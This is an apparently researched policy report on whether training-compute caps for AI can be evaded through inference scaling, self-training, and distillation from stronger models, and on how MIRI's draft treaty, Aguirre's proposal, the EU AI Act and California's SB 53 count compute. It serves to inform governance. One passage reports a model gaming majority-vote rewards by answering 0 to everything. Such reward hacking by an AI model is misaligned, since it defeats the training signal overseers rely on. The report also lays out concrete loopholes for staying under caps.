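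Neither version of the figure is precise. Each training-compute group covers half an order of magnitude, so if the labels 10^24 and 10^25 mark the lower edges of two groups, the training compute of the models in them could differ by 3 to 32 times. The training compute of most closed models is also an estimate. Token counts are an imperfect measure of inference compute, because larger models use more compute per token. By the usual recipe, the most efficient model size grows with the square root of training compute, so a model with a tenth of the training compute is about 3.2 times smaller and uses 3.2 times less compute per token. On that assumption, generating 14 times the tokens takes only about 4.5 times the inference compute, so the trade is better for the developer than the token counts suggest.

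By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that longer thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same effect as increasing training compute about 3.2 times, but took 10 to 20 times more output. At that rate, replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes 2 to 2.6 orders of magnitude more inference.

Ruiloba Portilla regards the exchange rate as evidence against Ord's 10^24 example, but the figures support Ord on this point. At 1.16 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of training compute, replacing three orders of training would take about 3.5 orders of inference, fewer than the four in Ord's example. However, the GPQA result covers only one tenfold step in training compute, and nothing in the data shows a model taking three such steps in a row.

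The analysis comes closest to a controlled comparison with two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much, so they fall on either side of a 10^24 FLOP cap. Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at low and high reasoning effort. The larger model was better at any given number of tokens, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations.

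These ratios are based on two points per model, so a small error in one score can change them considerably. They also don't show whether the smaller model at its high setting matches the larger one at its low setting, which is the comparison that matters under a cap.

Two of the post's conclusions contradict its own analysis. The first is that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks, because larger models gain more per token there. But if the smaller model gains less from extra tokens on hard tasks, inference is least able to make up for missing training on those tasks, and the gpt-oss results suggest this. The second is a warning that the gain per token is increasing on some benchmarks, whereas the analysis of successive half-years finds no consistent trend, with a steady decline on AIME.

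### Why some studies find a plateau

Ruiloba Portilla found a plateau in every period and concludes that inference can add only a limited amount at a given level of training compute. AISI found no plateau in its cyber ranges up to 100 million tokens. The two results are easier to reconcile because the budgets hardly overlap. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts are totals for a whole benchmark, and GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If each run went through the set once, 1.6 million tokens is about 8,000 per question, roughly one twelve-thousandth of AISI's largest budget for a single attempt.

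In the public data, output length also depended on the model. When AISI raises a budget, it gives the same model more room on the same task. In Ruiloba Portilla's chart, the higher token bands contain different models from the lower ones, and some of them may write a lot because they are inefficient or struggling with the questions. Averaging the ten best scores in each band adds another distortion. The top ten are a small, select share of the models in a crowded band but may be nearly all of them in a sparse one, so the average can fall at the extremes of the token range even if every model improves with more tokens. Scores also have little room to rise on questions that the best models have nearly mastered.

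Some plateaus are real, including some under imposed budgets. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems, raising the thinking budget from 500 tokens to 16,000 in steps of 500. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then declined. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if, at the budget limit, it is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. They found flat curves on most of their benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models flattened before 5 million tokens when they had no feedback on whether their answers were right.

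The same test gave different results on cyber tasks. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's shorter tasks, and three of five were still improving at 100 million on the corporate network. The other two were the oldest and the newest. McFadyen and colleagues think the oldest had reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had already completed most of the steps.

On long tasks, the average score across models can keep rising after many of them have stopped improving. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks that take hours. Average scores rose in every interval, from 38.3 to 44.9 over the period they compared, but the share of models still improving on a typical task fell from 83% to 48%.

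What an agent lacks at the start also limits how much it gains from extra inference. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent had to improve another model by post-training it. On simple maths problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder problems, extra tokens refined the agent's initial strategy but did not lead it to a better one. This corresponds to the upright arm of the L, where more inference does not supply the missing idea, which has to come from training or from outside.

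The position of that arm depends on more than training compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown from one half-year to the next, but says the data are too sparse to tell whether this holds among models with equal training compute. If it does, better post-training and scaffolding are moving the arm to the left, and a cap that was low enough when negotiators agreed to it would gradually become too high.

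### Training a model to be sampled many times

Most of these comparisons use models that their developers trained without a particular inference budget in mind. A developer under a cap would plan for heavy inference from the beginning. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, work out what that involves for repeated sampling. With N parameters, D training tokens and k attempts at each question, the developer looks for the best performance subject to

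6ND ≤ training budget, and 2Nk ≤ inference budget per token of output.

A smaller model can be trained on more data within a limit on training compute and can make more attempts within a limit on inference compute. The standard recipe of about 20 training tokens per parameter does not account for the inference limit. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, and found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained for much longer.

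The researchers then tested this with real models, all trained with about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. On a set of simple reasoning questions, a 37-million-parameter model succeeded 57.9% of the time, against 18.4% for the best model trained by the standard recipe, which had 901 million parameters. The inference budget allowed the small model 27 attempts and the large model one. The small, long-trained models did better on all eight tasks, and they still did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

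So a cap on training FLOP leaves developers free to choose a balance of model size and training data that suits heavy inference, and measurements on existing models may understate what developers could achieve. The evidence is limited, though. It counts a question as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes that somebody can recognise the right one. The models tested were also hundreds of times smaller than any a cap would target. For tasks where the user gets one answer and cannot check it, the better response to a cap is still a larger model trained on less data.

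Roberts and colleagues used two formulas, which agree closely over the range they tested but have opposite implications for plateaus. One predicts a loss for the task:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. More attempts shrink only the last term, so even with unlimited attempts the loss is still E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Only more training can lower this floor, which is why the equal-performance curve has an upright arm. Their second formula gives each question its own chance of success on one attempt, with these chances spread between 0 and 1. With enough attempts, success becomes nearly certain even on questions where that chance is tiny, so predicted success climbs towards 100% and the curve has no upright arm. Data from modest numbers of attempts cannot be used to tell which formula is right.

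Training also affects how quickly repeated attempts reduce failures. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the share of questions unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b). More training data raises b until it reaches a limit set by how many very hard questions there are. If b is 0.25, halving the failures takes 16 times as many attempts, and if training raises b to 0.5, it takes only 4 times as many. Levi recommends using compute for training until b stops rising, and for more attempts after that. A cap that stopped training before this point would leave a model that solves fewer questions on the first attempt and also gains less from each extra one. Levi's analysis trains only the last layer of a network and assumes perfect checking, so it gives a reason to expect this pattern in large language models but does not estimate its size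 there.

### How much inference can replace, by type of task

Inference beyond ordinary budgets replaces very little training compute on questions that depend mainly on knowledge or judgement and provide no feedback along the way. The clearest example is HealthBench, where every model levelled off within the usual budget. A 10^24 FLOP cap would remain fairly effective for such work, apart from what developers gain by changing the size of the model.

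For closed questions in maths and science, a reasonable estimate is that extra inference can replace a factor of 3 to 10 in training compute. The low end comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the high end from Ruiloba Portilla's GPQA comparison and from Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate for answers that are hard to check. Inference could bring a model at the 10^24 FLOP cap up to the level of one trained with between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying this range by the full tenfold gain from reasoning training would double-count some of the benefit, since that gain already includes a good deal of longer thinking.

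On long agent tasks with feedback, such as programming and cyber attacks, extra inference can probably replace a factor of 10 to 100 in training compute. This is an estimate based on the range of token budgets over which extra inference helps, because no study has measured the trade-off on such tasks with models of known training compute. Going from 1 million to 100 million tokens increases inference by two orders of magnitude. If it takes one to two orders of magnitude of inference to replace one of training, that increase replaces one to two orders of magnitude of training compute. The factor could be higher for the newest models, which were often still improving at the largest budgets. It could also be close to 1 for models too weak to make progress on these tasks, and a low enough cap might keep models that weak.

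The published evidence supports a factor of up to 1,000, enough for Ord's step from 10^24 to 10^27, only where a computer can check answers with little computation and failed attempts do no harm. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that this takes a million times more inference. For the model with 100 billion parameters, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each require 2 × 10^20 FLOP, about a week's work for one A100 chip at full speed. Almost anyone with the weights could therefore achieve this gain, provided that the model gets the answer right at least once in a million attempts. Searching for a flaw in a copy of some software suits this approach well, but attacking a live network does not, because every failed attempt may alert the defenders.

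## Using inference to produce training data

Extra inference normally improves only the task at hand, and the next task costs just as much. A developer can make the gain last by saving the answers and training a model on them:

1. Run a model on many problems with much more inference than usual, such as long reasoning or hundreds of attempts at each problem.
2. Keep the best answers and train a model of similar size to give them directly.
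3. Start again with the new model.

Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means running a model with heavy use of inference, and distillation here means training the model on the resulting output.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The clearest success is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. Its network started with random weights. For any board position, the network estimated how likely a skilled player was to choose each move and how likely the current player was to win. During training, the program called the network thousands of times before each move to search through possible continuations, which found better moves than the network could alone. After every 25,000 games the program played against itself, the network was adjusted to bring its move estimates closer to the search's choices and its win estimates closer to the actual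 results. The improved network then guided the next round of searches. Google DeepMind (2017) describes the improvement in each round as small.

By Ord's account, after 36 hours the small improvements had taken the program past the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, with an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Training had therefore taught the network to play at a professional level, but it still needed to search before each move to play at a superhuman level.

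Nearly all the compute in a loop like this goes into producing the games. Suppose each move takes 1,000 calls to the network, and the network is trained on each position once. Training on a position takes about three times as much compute as a single call, so it accounts for 0.3% of the total. A rule that counted only the compute used to update the weights would miss the other 99.7%.

### Ord's argument about language models

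Ord suggests that the same loop might work for language models. A developer could start with GPT-4o, amplify it with long reasoning as in o1, and train a new model to give answers of the same quality without the reasoning. The new model could then reason at length and reach answers that the first model could not. Each round might take much less time than a new pretraining run.

This is Ord's second challenge to compute thresholds, and Ruiloba Portilla finds it harder to dismiss than the argument about inference at deployment. If the loop works, inference gives the model a lasting ability, while the training step in each round may stay small. However, recorded training compute stays low only if the rules exclude the compute used to generate answers. Ord expects the EU's AI law to count that compute.

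A less ambitious use of the same idea is to add the best answers to a new model's pretraining data. Ord thinks this would mainly let developers resume scaling up pretraining, which a cap would prevent. But better data could also improve a model trained within the cap.

Ord is unsure whether the full loop would work. It might level off quickly, take too long per round or need years of engineering. Each round might also require a larger model, in which case a training cap would restrict the loop after all. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a developer make the loop work on language models, although there were reports that OpenAI had used output from o1 to train o3.

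### Why open-ended tasks are harder

The rules of Go determine who has won, so every game gives a Go program reliable information about its play. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language tasks often have no dependable automatic check. Mathematics and programming come closest to Go, because a computer can check a proof or run code.

For essays, Ord suggests in his original article for Forethought generating many drafts, editing them several times and keeping those that rate highest for originality and insight and have no detectable errors. But if a model rates the drafts, the next model also picks up the rater's mistakes.

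A majority vote can also substitute for a check. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes rewarding a model when its answer agrees with most of its other attempts. This can help as long as the majority is right more often than a single attempt, but a model can earn the reward without solving anything. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way on science questions ended up giving the answer 0 to unrelated problems. On one question it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because all its attempts agreed.

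The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which majority-vote rewards helped at first, but performance suddenly collapsed when training continued. It also cites evidence that repeatedly pretraining models on their own text does not by itself improve them. The reported gains depended on how people designed the prompts and filtered the results.

### Gains over repeated rounds

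*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model can improve by judging its own answers. A 4-billion-parameter model attempted logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. It marked its own attempts, then trained on the difference between those it had marked right and those it had marked wrong. Its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three.

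Even these small later gains are doubtful, because the scores for the second and third rounds are the best of several settings, and some other settings scored as low as 40.4%. A second round that used the true answers instead of the model's own marks raised accuracy to 53.2%, so the model could still learn from these puzzles but could not mark its answers well enough. Self-marking worked much better in a 12-billion-parameter model that also revised its answers. That model reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached when trained on true answers. When trained on open-ended problems, though, the smaller model gained only 1.6 points on a standard maths test.

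A model can keep improving on training data it generates for longer when a reliable outside check verifies the answers. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), three copies of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on tasks they had written, with a code interpreter supplying the correct answers. Each copy was then tested on 889 questions that the original model had not answered correctly. Together, the copies gave 103 correct answers after the first round, 172 after the second and 209 after the third. Each copy improved in every round, but the combined gain shrank from 103 to 69 to 37, and the final total was still less than 8% of the 2,667 possible correct answers.

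Other experiments also found diminishing gains. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran five rounds with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Two standard methods improved the model and then made it worse, possibly because it trained too much on easy examples. A third method, which collected more difficult examples, kept improving the model by smaller and smaller amounts. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) tested models on visual puzzles that they solve by writing programs. Models of every size kept benefiting from further rounds, though the gains could slow. Models trained on a pool of solutions from several models did much better than models trained only on their own.

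That result fits the argument in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) that self-training stalls when each round produces more data but nothing new that the model can learn. The paper's remedies include bringing in outside information and giving the model more parameters and a larger inference budget as the rounds go on. A cap on training compute would make it harder to keep adding parameters.

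The gains can still match those from a sizeable increase in pretraining. *UCoder* (2025) put models through six rounds of programming practice, selecting answers based on the results of running their code. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.2% on a test of basic programming, close to the 86.2% of a 32-billion-parameter baseline. If both had the same amount of pretraining data, the compute-equivalent gain on this test was a little under 4.6. The six rounds improved the larger model by only 3.0 to 4.9 points across the tests, compared with 6.1 to 13.2 for the smaller one. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much the practice would help a large one.

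For the loop to keep improving a model, as it did with AlphaGo Zero, the model has to get better when it thinks at length as well as when it answers directly. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) measured both in *On-Policy Self-Training*. They gave a small Google model, Gemma 4 E2B, only the names of topics, and it wrote its own questions with reasoning and answers. One copy of the model, the teacher, received the question, reasoning and answer, while another, the student, received only the question. Training moved the student's predictions for each next token towards the teacher's.

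On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model's score without thinking rose from 37.5% to 47.7%. Before this training it scored 69.9% with thinking, so the method closed about a third of the gap between the two modes. A version trained and tested with thinking reached 71.1%, a gain of only 1.2 points. On school maths problems, however, the score with thinking rose from 72.7% to 80.9%. Sick and colleagues state that their method can only amplify knowledge the model already has.

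These experiments support a limited version of Ord's argument. Small models can turn some of their inference into lasting ability, especially where a computer can check the answers, but the gains usually shrink within a few rounds. None of the experiments ran for close to as many rounds as AlphaGo Zero, which had about a thousand. They also used models far smaller than the leading ones, and Qi and colleagues' 12-billion-parameter result suggests that larger models may be better at checking their own work.

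### Smaller models and cheaper answers

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the loop in public data on model sizes and prices. Models are shrinking relative to the most efficient (compute-optimal) size for their training compute, with the ratio halving roughly every 15 months (a factor of about 0.58 per year). Smaller models can produce more training answers for the same inference compute.

The cost of running a fixed set of benchmarks has fallen much faster. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model to have reached each of several score levels on an Artificial Analysis index, multiplying its price per token by the number of tokens it used. The median rate of decline was 73-fold a year, but the estimate depends heavily on the method. Giving more weight to the score levels with the most precise trends gives about 32,000-fold a year. Leaving out one level, where the high cost of o1 distorts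 the trend, reduces the weighted figure to 27-fold.

A set of training answers that costs $10 million to generate would cost about $140,000 a year later if costs fell 73-fold, $370,000 if they fell 27-fold and $310 if they fell 32,000-fold. A 32,000-fold decline is hard to believe, but even a 27-fold decline would make it much cheaper to generate data on a large scale.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the conditions for the loop are in place but that the data are not enough to tell whether developers are running it. Both trends have another obvious cause, since companies want to serve their customers cheaply. The cost trend also measures the cost of matching earlier models' performance, while the loop needs answers better than the current model normally gives, which may remain expensive. Prices are also an unreliable guide to FLOP, since cheaper chips or lower profit margins can lower them.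 Such savings would make no difference under a rule that counted the FLOP used to generate answers.

The trend toward smaller models may itself limit the loop. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that models stop being practical below about 30% of the compute-optimal size. A line of models that started at the optimal size and shrank at the current rate would reach that point in a little over two years. The limit is uncertain, because another study that Ruiloba Portilla cites found that loss was no worse in much smaller models. A third study found that models below a critical size cannot learn rare and complex tasks however much data they receive, because common tasks take up their capacity. If that is right, a very small model could generate answers with little compute but could not learn the hardest ones.

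### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by training on the answers of a stronger model, which is the usual form of distillation. The student model can gain a lot in one round because it doesn't have to produce good answers itself first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation, which includes distillation within a company, from adversarial distillation.

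On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of industrial-scale adversarial distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies' advisory covers activity since late 2024, names companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax, and describes which US models each company targeted and how each company disguised its requests. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms, and that the agencies see distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. China rejected the accusations the next day (Associated Press, 2026).

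Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, November 2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but the article doesn't measure how much worse the Chinese models would be without it.

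One of Reuters' examples shows how little compute the student model may need. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. If each example had 2,000 tokens, one training pass would take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP cap. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

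Distillation from a stronger model could weaken a cap even if the student remains well behind its teacher. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP before the cap could teach any number of models that stay below a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Those students could be more capable than the negotiators expected any model under the cap to be.

### Which computation to count

Suppose that a teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and has 200 billion active parameters. It writes 2.5 trillion tokens of answers, which takes 10^24 FLOP. The developer keeps the best two-thirds and trains a 10-billion-parameter student on them once, which takes 10^23 FLOP. The total recorded for the student depends on the rule:

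| What the rule counts | Recorded total (FLOP) | Compared with a 10^24 FLOP cap |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 10^23 | A tenth of the limit |
| The student's training and the generation of the answers | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10% over the limit |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | About 1.01 × 10^26 | About 100 times the limit |

Counting only the student's training is simplest, but it lets the developer use ten times as much compute on the answers without recording any of it. Adding the compute for generating the answers closes that gap if the rule includes discarded answers. If it counted only the answers the student trained on, the total would be about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the cap. The rule would also have to cover shared data, since ten developers might train on the same answers and some of them might not know how much compute it took to produce them.

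Including the teacher's training accounts for the source of much of the student's ability, but not for how much the student learned. A student trained on 5,000 of the teacher's answers would have the same 10^26 FLOP added to its total as one trained on trillions of tokens. Applied strictly, the rule could also cover models whose training data included a little of the teacher's writing from the internet.

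When a model trains on its own answers, the total also depends on whether the count carries over from one round to the next. Suppose a model takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain, and each round uses 10^23 FLOP to generate answers and 10^22 to train on them. After ten rounds, a running count of training alone would be 6 × 10^23 FLOP, below the cap. If the count included generation, it would pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in the fifth round and reach 1.6 × 10^24 by the tenth. If the rule treated each round's model as new and counted only its latest training, the count for every model after the first would be just 10^22 FLOP.

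## How laws and proposed agreements count compute

Existing rules and proposals count compute differently. A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would cap compute outright, as would the proposal in Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2025. The European Union and California also count training compute, but only to decide which developers have extra duties.

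### Training runs in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run of more than 10^22 FLOP would first have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. The body that administers the agreement could exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

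Article II of the draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play all qualify, and so do large searches for the best training settings if they update parameters. This definition is much broader than the usual practice of counting only the final pretraining run. It also seems to cover the discarded attempts in reinforcement learning, because generating them is part of the process that updates the parameters.

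The draft by Scher and colleagues prevents developers from lowering their compute total by using lower-precision numbers. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the 16-bit numbers that the draft uses as its standard. If an 8-bit operation counted as half of a 16-bit one, a developer could fit twice as many operations under the limit. The draft therefore counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

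Prompting changes no parameters, so it does not count as a training run, however much compute it uses. The agreement would also restrict research on methods for creating frontier models, but its definition of those methods excludes anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, including prompting and scaffolding. Developers could therefore keep improving the software around existing models, even though scaffolding accounts for some of the largest gains on long tasks.

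Training data written by another model is harder to classify under these rules. The compute used to write it appears to fall outside the total, because the model writing it is only running. However, the restricted methods include data generation, and any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could therefore refuse a large run that relied on distillation, whatever its FLOP total. Nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP. The Shanghai researchers who fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on o1's answers needed roughly a thousandth of that amount, and a model of that size could train on about 23 billion tokens before reaching the threshold.

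### One run or a model's whole history

Article IV's limits apply to each run, and neither Article IV nor Article II has a rule for adding successive runs together. A developer could pretrain a model with 10^24 FLOP and then do ten post-training runs of 10^23 FLOP each. The model would have received 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training in total without any single run exceeding a limit.

Scher and colleagues probably do not intend this, since elsewhere they describe the restriction as a limit on total training FLOP. The inspectors could also refuse to approve the later runs. But a developer would not need their approval for runs just under 10^22 FLOP, and a hundred of those add up to almost 10^24. A clause that counted all the training in a model's history, whoever carried it out, would remove the problem.

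It is also unclear which models the lower limit covers. Article IV applies it to any post-training run, but according to the accompanying notes, it is meant for models that already exist when the agreement starts. The answer affects how much reinforcement learning a developer could do on a new model in one run. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning reached about 28% of training compute, which would be 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP for a model at the 10^24 limit. If the lower limit applied to new models, a developer could not do that much in one run but could split it across three.

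### Models that already exist

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train by mid-2025. The draft lets people keep using these models and counts any further training of them as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP. Developers have released the weights of many of them, so governments cannot stop people from running them but can stop large modifications. Governments could order companies to shut down closed models, but the draft leaves those in use too, because it aims to preserve the benefits of current AI. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting limits below the existing maximum, but that treaty, unlike the draft, made navies scrap ships they already had.

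The limit of 10^23 FLOP would stop the most compute-intensive post-training. If a developer used Composer 2.5's reported ratio of post-training to base-model compute on a base model that took 10^24 FLOP, post-training would take 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 57 times the limit.

The draft's limit might not stop the step that created the first reasoning models. DeepSeek used about 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. At the rated speed of the draft's reference chip, Nvidia's H100, which performs 990 trillion operations per second, that would come to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5–20% of peak speed, so the real figure would be between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22, which is within the limit. (Scher and colleagues' rounded totals for DeepSeek's base model and the finished R1, 3 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24, leave room for more post-training than this.)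 Such a run would still need the inspectors' approval. Whether they would treat reasoning training as an approved technique matters a great deal, because its estimated gain in early reasoning models is around tenfold on maths and science.

The head of the administering body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Since the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, either country could weaken the agreement by refusing to approve lower thresholds.

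### Why the draft leaves inference free

Scher and colleagues leave inference unrestricted because they want people to keep the benefits of existing models, and because controls on inference would be more invasive. But if a model that exists when the agreement starts could cause catastrophic harm simply by running, they write, governments would have to control both inference and training. The same applies to a model that could automate much of AI development, since it could find more efficient algorithms to make up for the limits on hardware.

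They wrote this in 2025 and cited inference scaling in OpenAI's first reasoning models as an early sign that the situation could get worse. In a companion post, MIRI says it is unsure about the effects of post-training and inference, among other things. It describes its main limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available before the agreement.

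The gamble on existing models may matter more than the one on new models. Under the draft, the strongest legal models would be those trained before the cap, with up to hundreds of times more compute than a new model would be allowed. They can also use large token budgets. By 2026 Mythos Preview could complete AISI's attack on an undefended simulated network. That is closer to the condition Scher and colleagues set than anything the models of 2024 could do, though it isn't catastrophic harm. If an existing model met the condition, lowering the training limits would not help.

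The draft restricts inference indirectly by requiring any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Ord expects inference scaling to make open-weight models less important. If that is because weights are less useful without many chips to run them, the draft's chip rules would partly substitute for taking open models back. But 16 chips are plenty for a single task. Running a model with 100 billion parameters for 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in 21 minutes at full speed, or seven hours at 5% of full speed. The chip limit would restrict how many such tasks a person could run, but would hardly restrict how much compute each task could use.

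### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre proposes capping inference as well as training, and counting compute much more broadly. According to the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, governments would prohibit any model that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^20 FLOP/s.

The count starts from what Aguirre calls a compute causal graph. For a given model output, such as a paragraph of text, the graph includes every earlier computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. This covers generating the paragraph, training and fine-tuning the model, and any processing of its data. If another model wrote some of that data, that model's training is included too, and so on backwards. The tracing stops where a person made a significant change to the material.

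A model's training compute is all the compute in the graph that led to its weights. For a model trained once on human writing, this is the figure that developers usually report. Fine-tuning adds its own compute, and the compute used to prepare its data, to the original model's total. A distilled model's total includes all of its teacher's training compute. Earlier training stays in the total even when a model is trained in successive runs or changes hands, two cases that MIRI's draft leaves unclear.

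Aguirre's way of counting compute has a weakness where people intervene, because it excludes trial models that developers discard on the basis of human judgement. If a program chose the best of twenty trial models, all twenty would count, because a different result in any of them could have changed the choice. But if an engineer made the same choice from the same scores, only the winner would count. A developer could also pay people to edit a teacher model's answers, then argue that the edits were significant enough to exclude the teacher's compute from the total. Under MIRI's draft, the compute used in a large search for training settings counts no matter who makes the final choice.

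The cap on inference limits compute per second but not the total compute used on a task. The limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is the output of about 100,000 H100 chips at their rated speed. A 100-million-token run on the model with 100 billion parameters would use as much compute as the cap allows in a fifth of a second. The cap would therefore permit every experiment on inference scaling that McFadyen and colleagues or AISI describe. It would matter for a different danger, that of one system running extremely fast or a very large number of copies working on a problem together.

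Whether copies of a model count together depends on which of Aguirre's definitions a regulator applies. Under the causal-graph definition, agents that exchange messages belong to one system, while copies that serve unrelated customers do not. Aguirre also suggests a shortcut, using the total speed of the cluster, which would count all the copies together and could put a large commercial service over the cap.

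Aguirre would have governments register training runs above 10^25 FLOP and require clusters that can exceed 10^18 FLOP/s to get regular permission from a remote controller. An international agency could lower the proposal's compute caps to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if it judged that safe. The training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, so developers would have a lot of room under it even though the proposal counts compute broadly.

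### Thresholds in existing law

Laws in force use compute thresholds to trigger obligations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may still sell the model and train a larger one. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) records that an earlier US executive order used the same threshold for reporting. The government has since revoked that order.

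The EU AI Act counts compute cumulatively. A recital includes the compute for all activities meant to improve a model before its release, and lists pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The count therefore covers inference used to produce training data, as Ord expected. Ansari says the Act does not address inference, which is accurate only for running the finished model.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Cursor would probably exceed that threshold with Composer 2.5, because its later training apparently took several times the original compute. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took only a few per cent of the original compute, so a separate company could have done the same to a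 downloaded model without taking on those duties.

The one-third rule's allowance grows with the compute used to train the original model. An outside company could add 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10^24 before the rule applied, and 3.3 × 10^25 to one trained with 10^26. Shen and colleagues found that stronger base models gain more from reinforcement learning, so the rule allows the most additional training on the models likely to benefit most from it. MIRI's fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP avoids this problem but still allows repeated runs.

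SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. The total therefore includes post-training, which takes a growing share of compute. Read literally, the law also counts the original training compute of another developer's model toward the total of a developer that modifies it. It does not mention synthetic data.

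These rules count very different amounts of compute for the student model from the previous section. Its teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and 10^24 FLOP to write answers, and the student's own training took 10^23 FLOP.

| Rule | Limit or trigger | Generating the answers | Teacher's training | Running the finished model | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Ban above 10^24 FLOP per run | Apparently not counted | Not counted | Not limited | 10^23 |
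| Aguirre's proposal | Ban above 10^27 FLOP | Counted | Counted | At most 10^20 FLOP/s | 1.01 × 10^26 |
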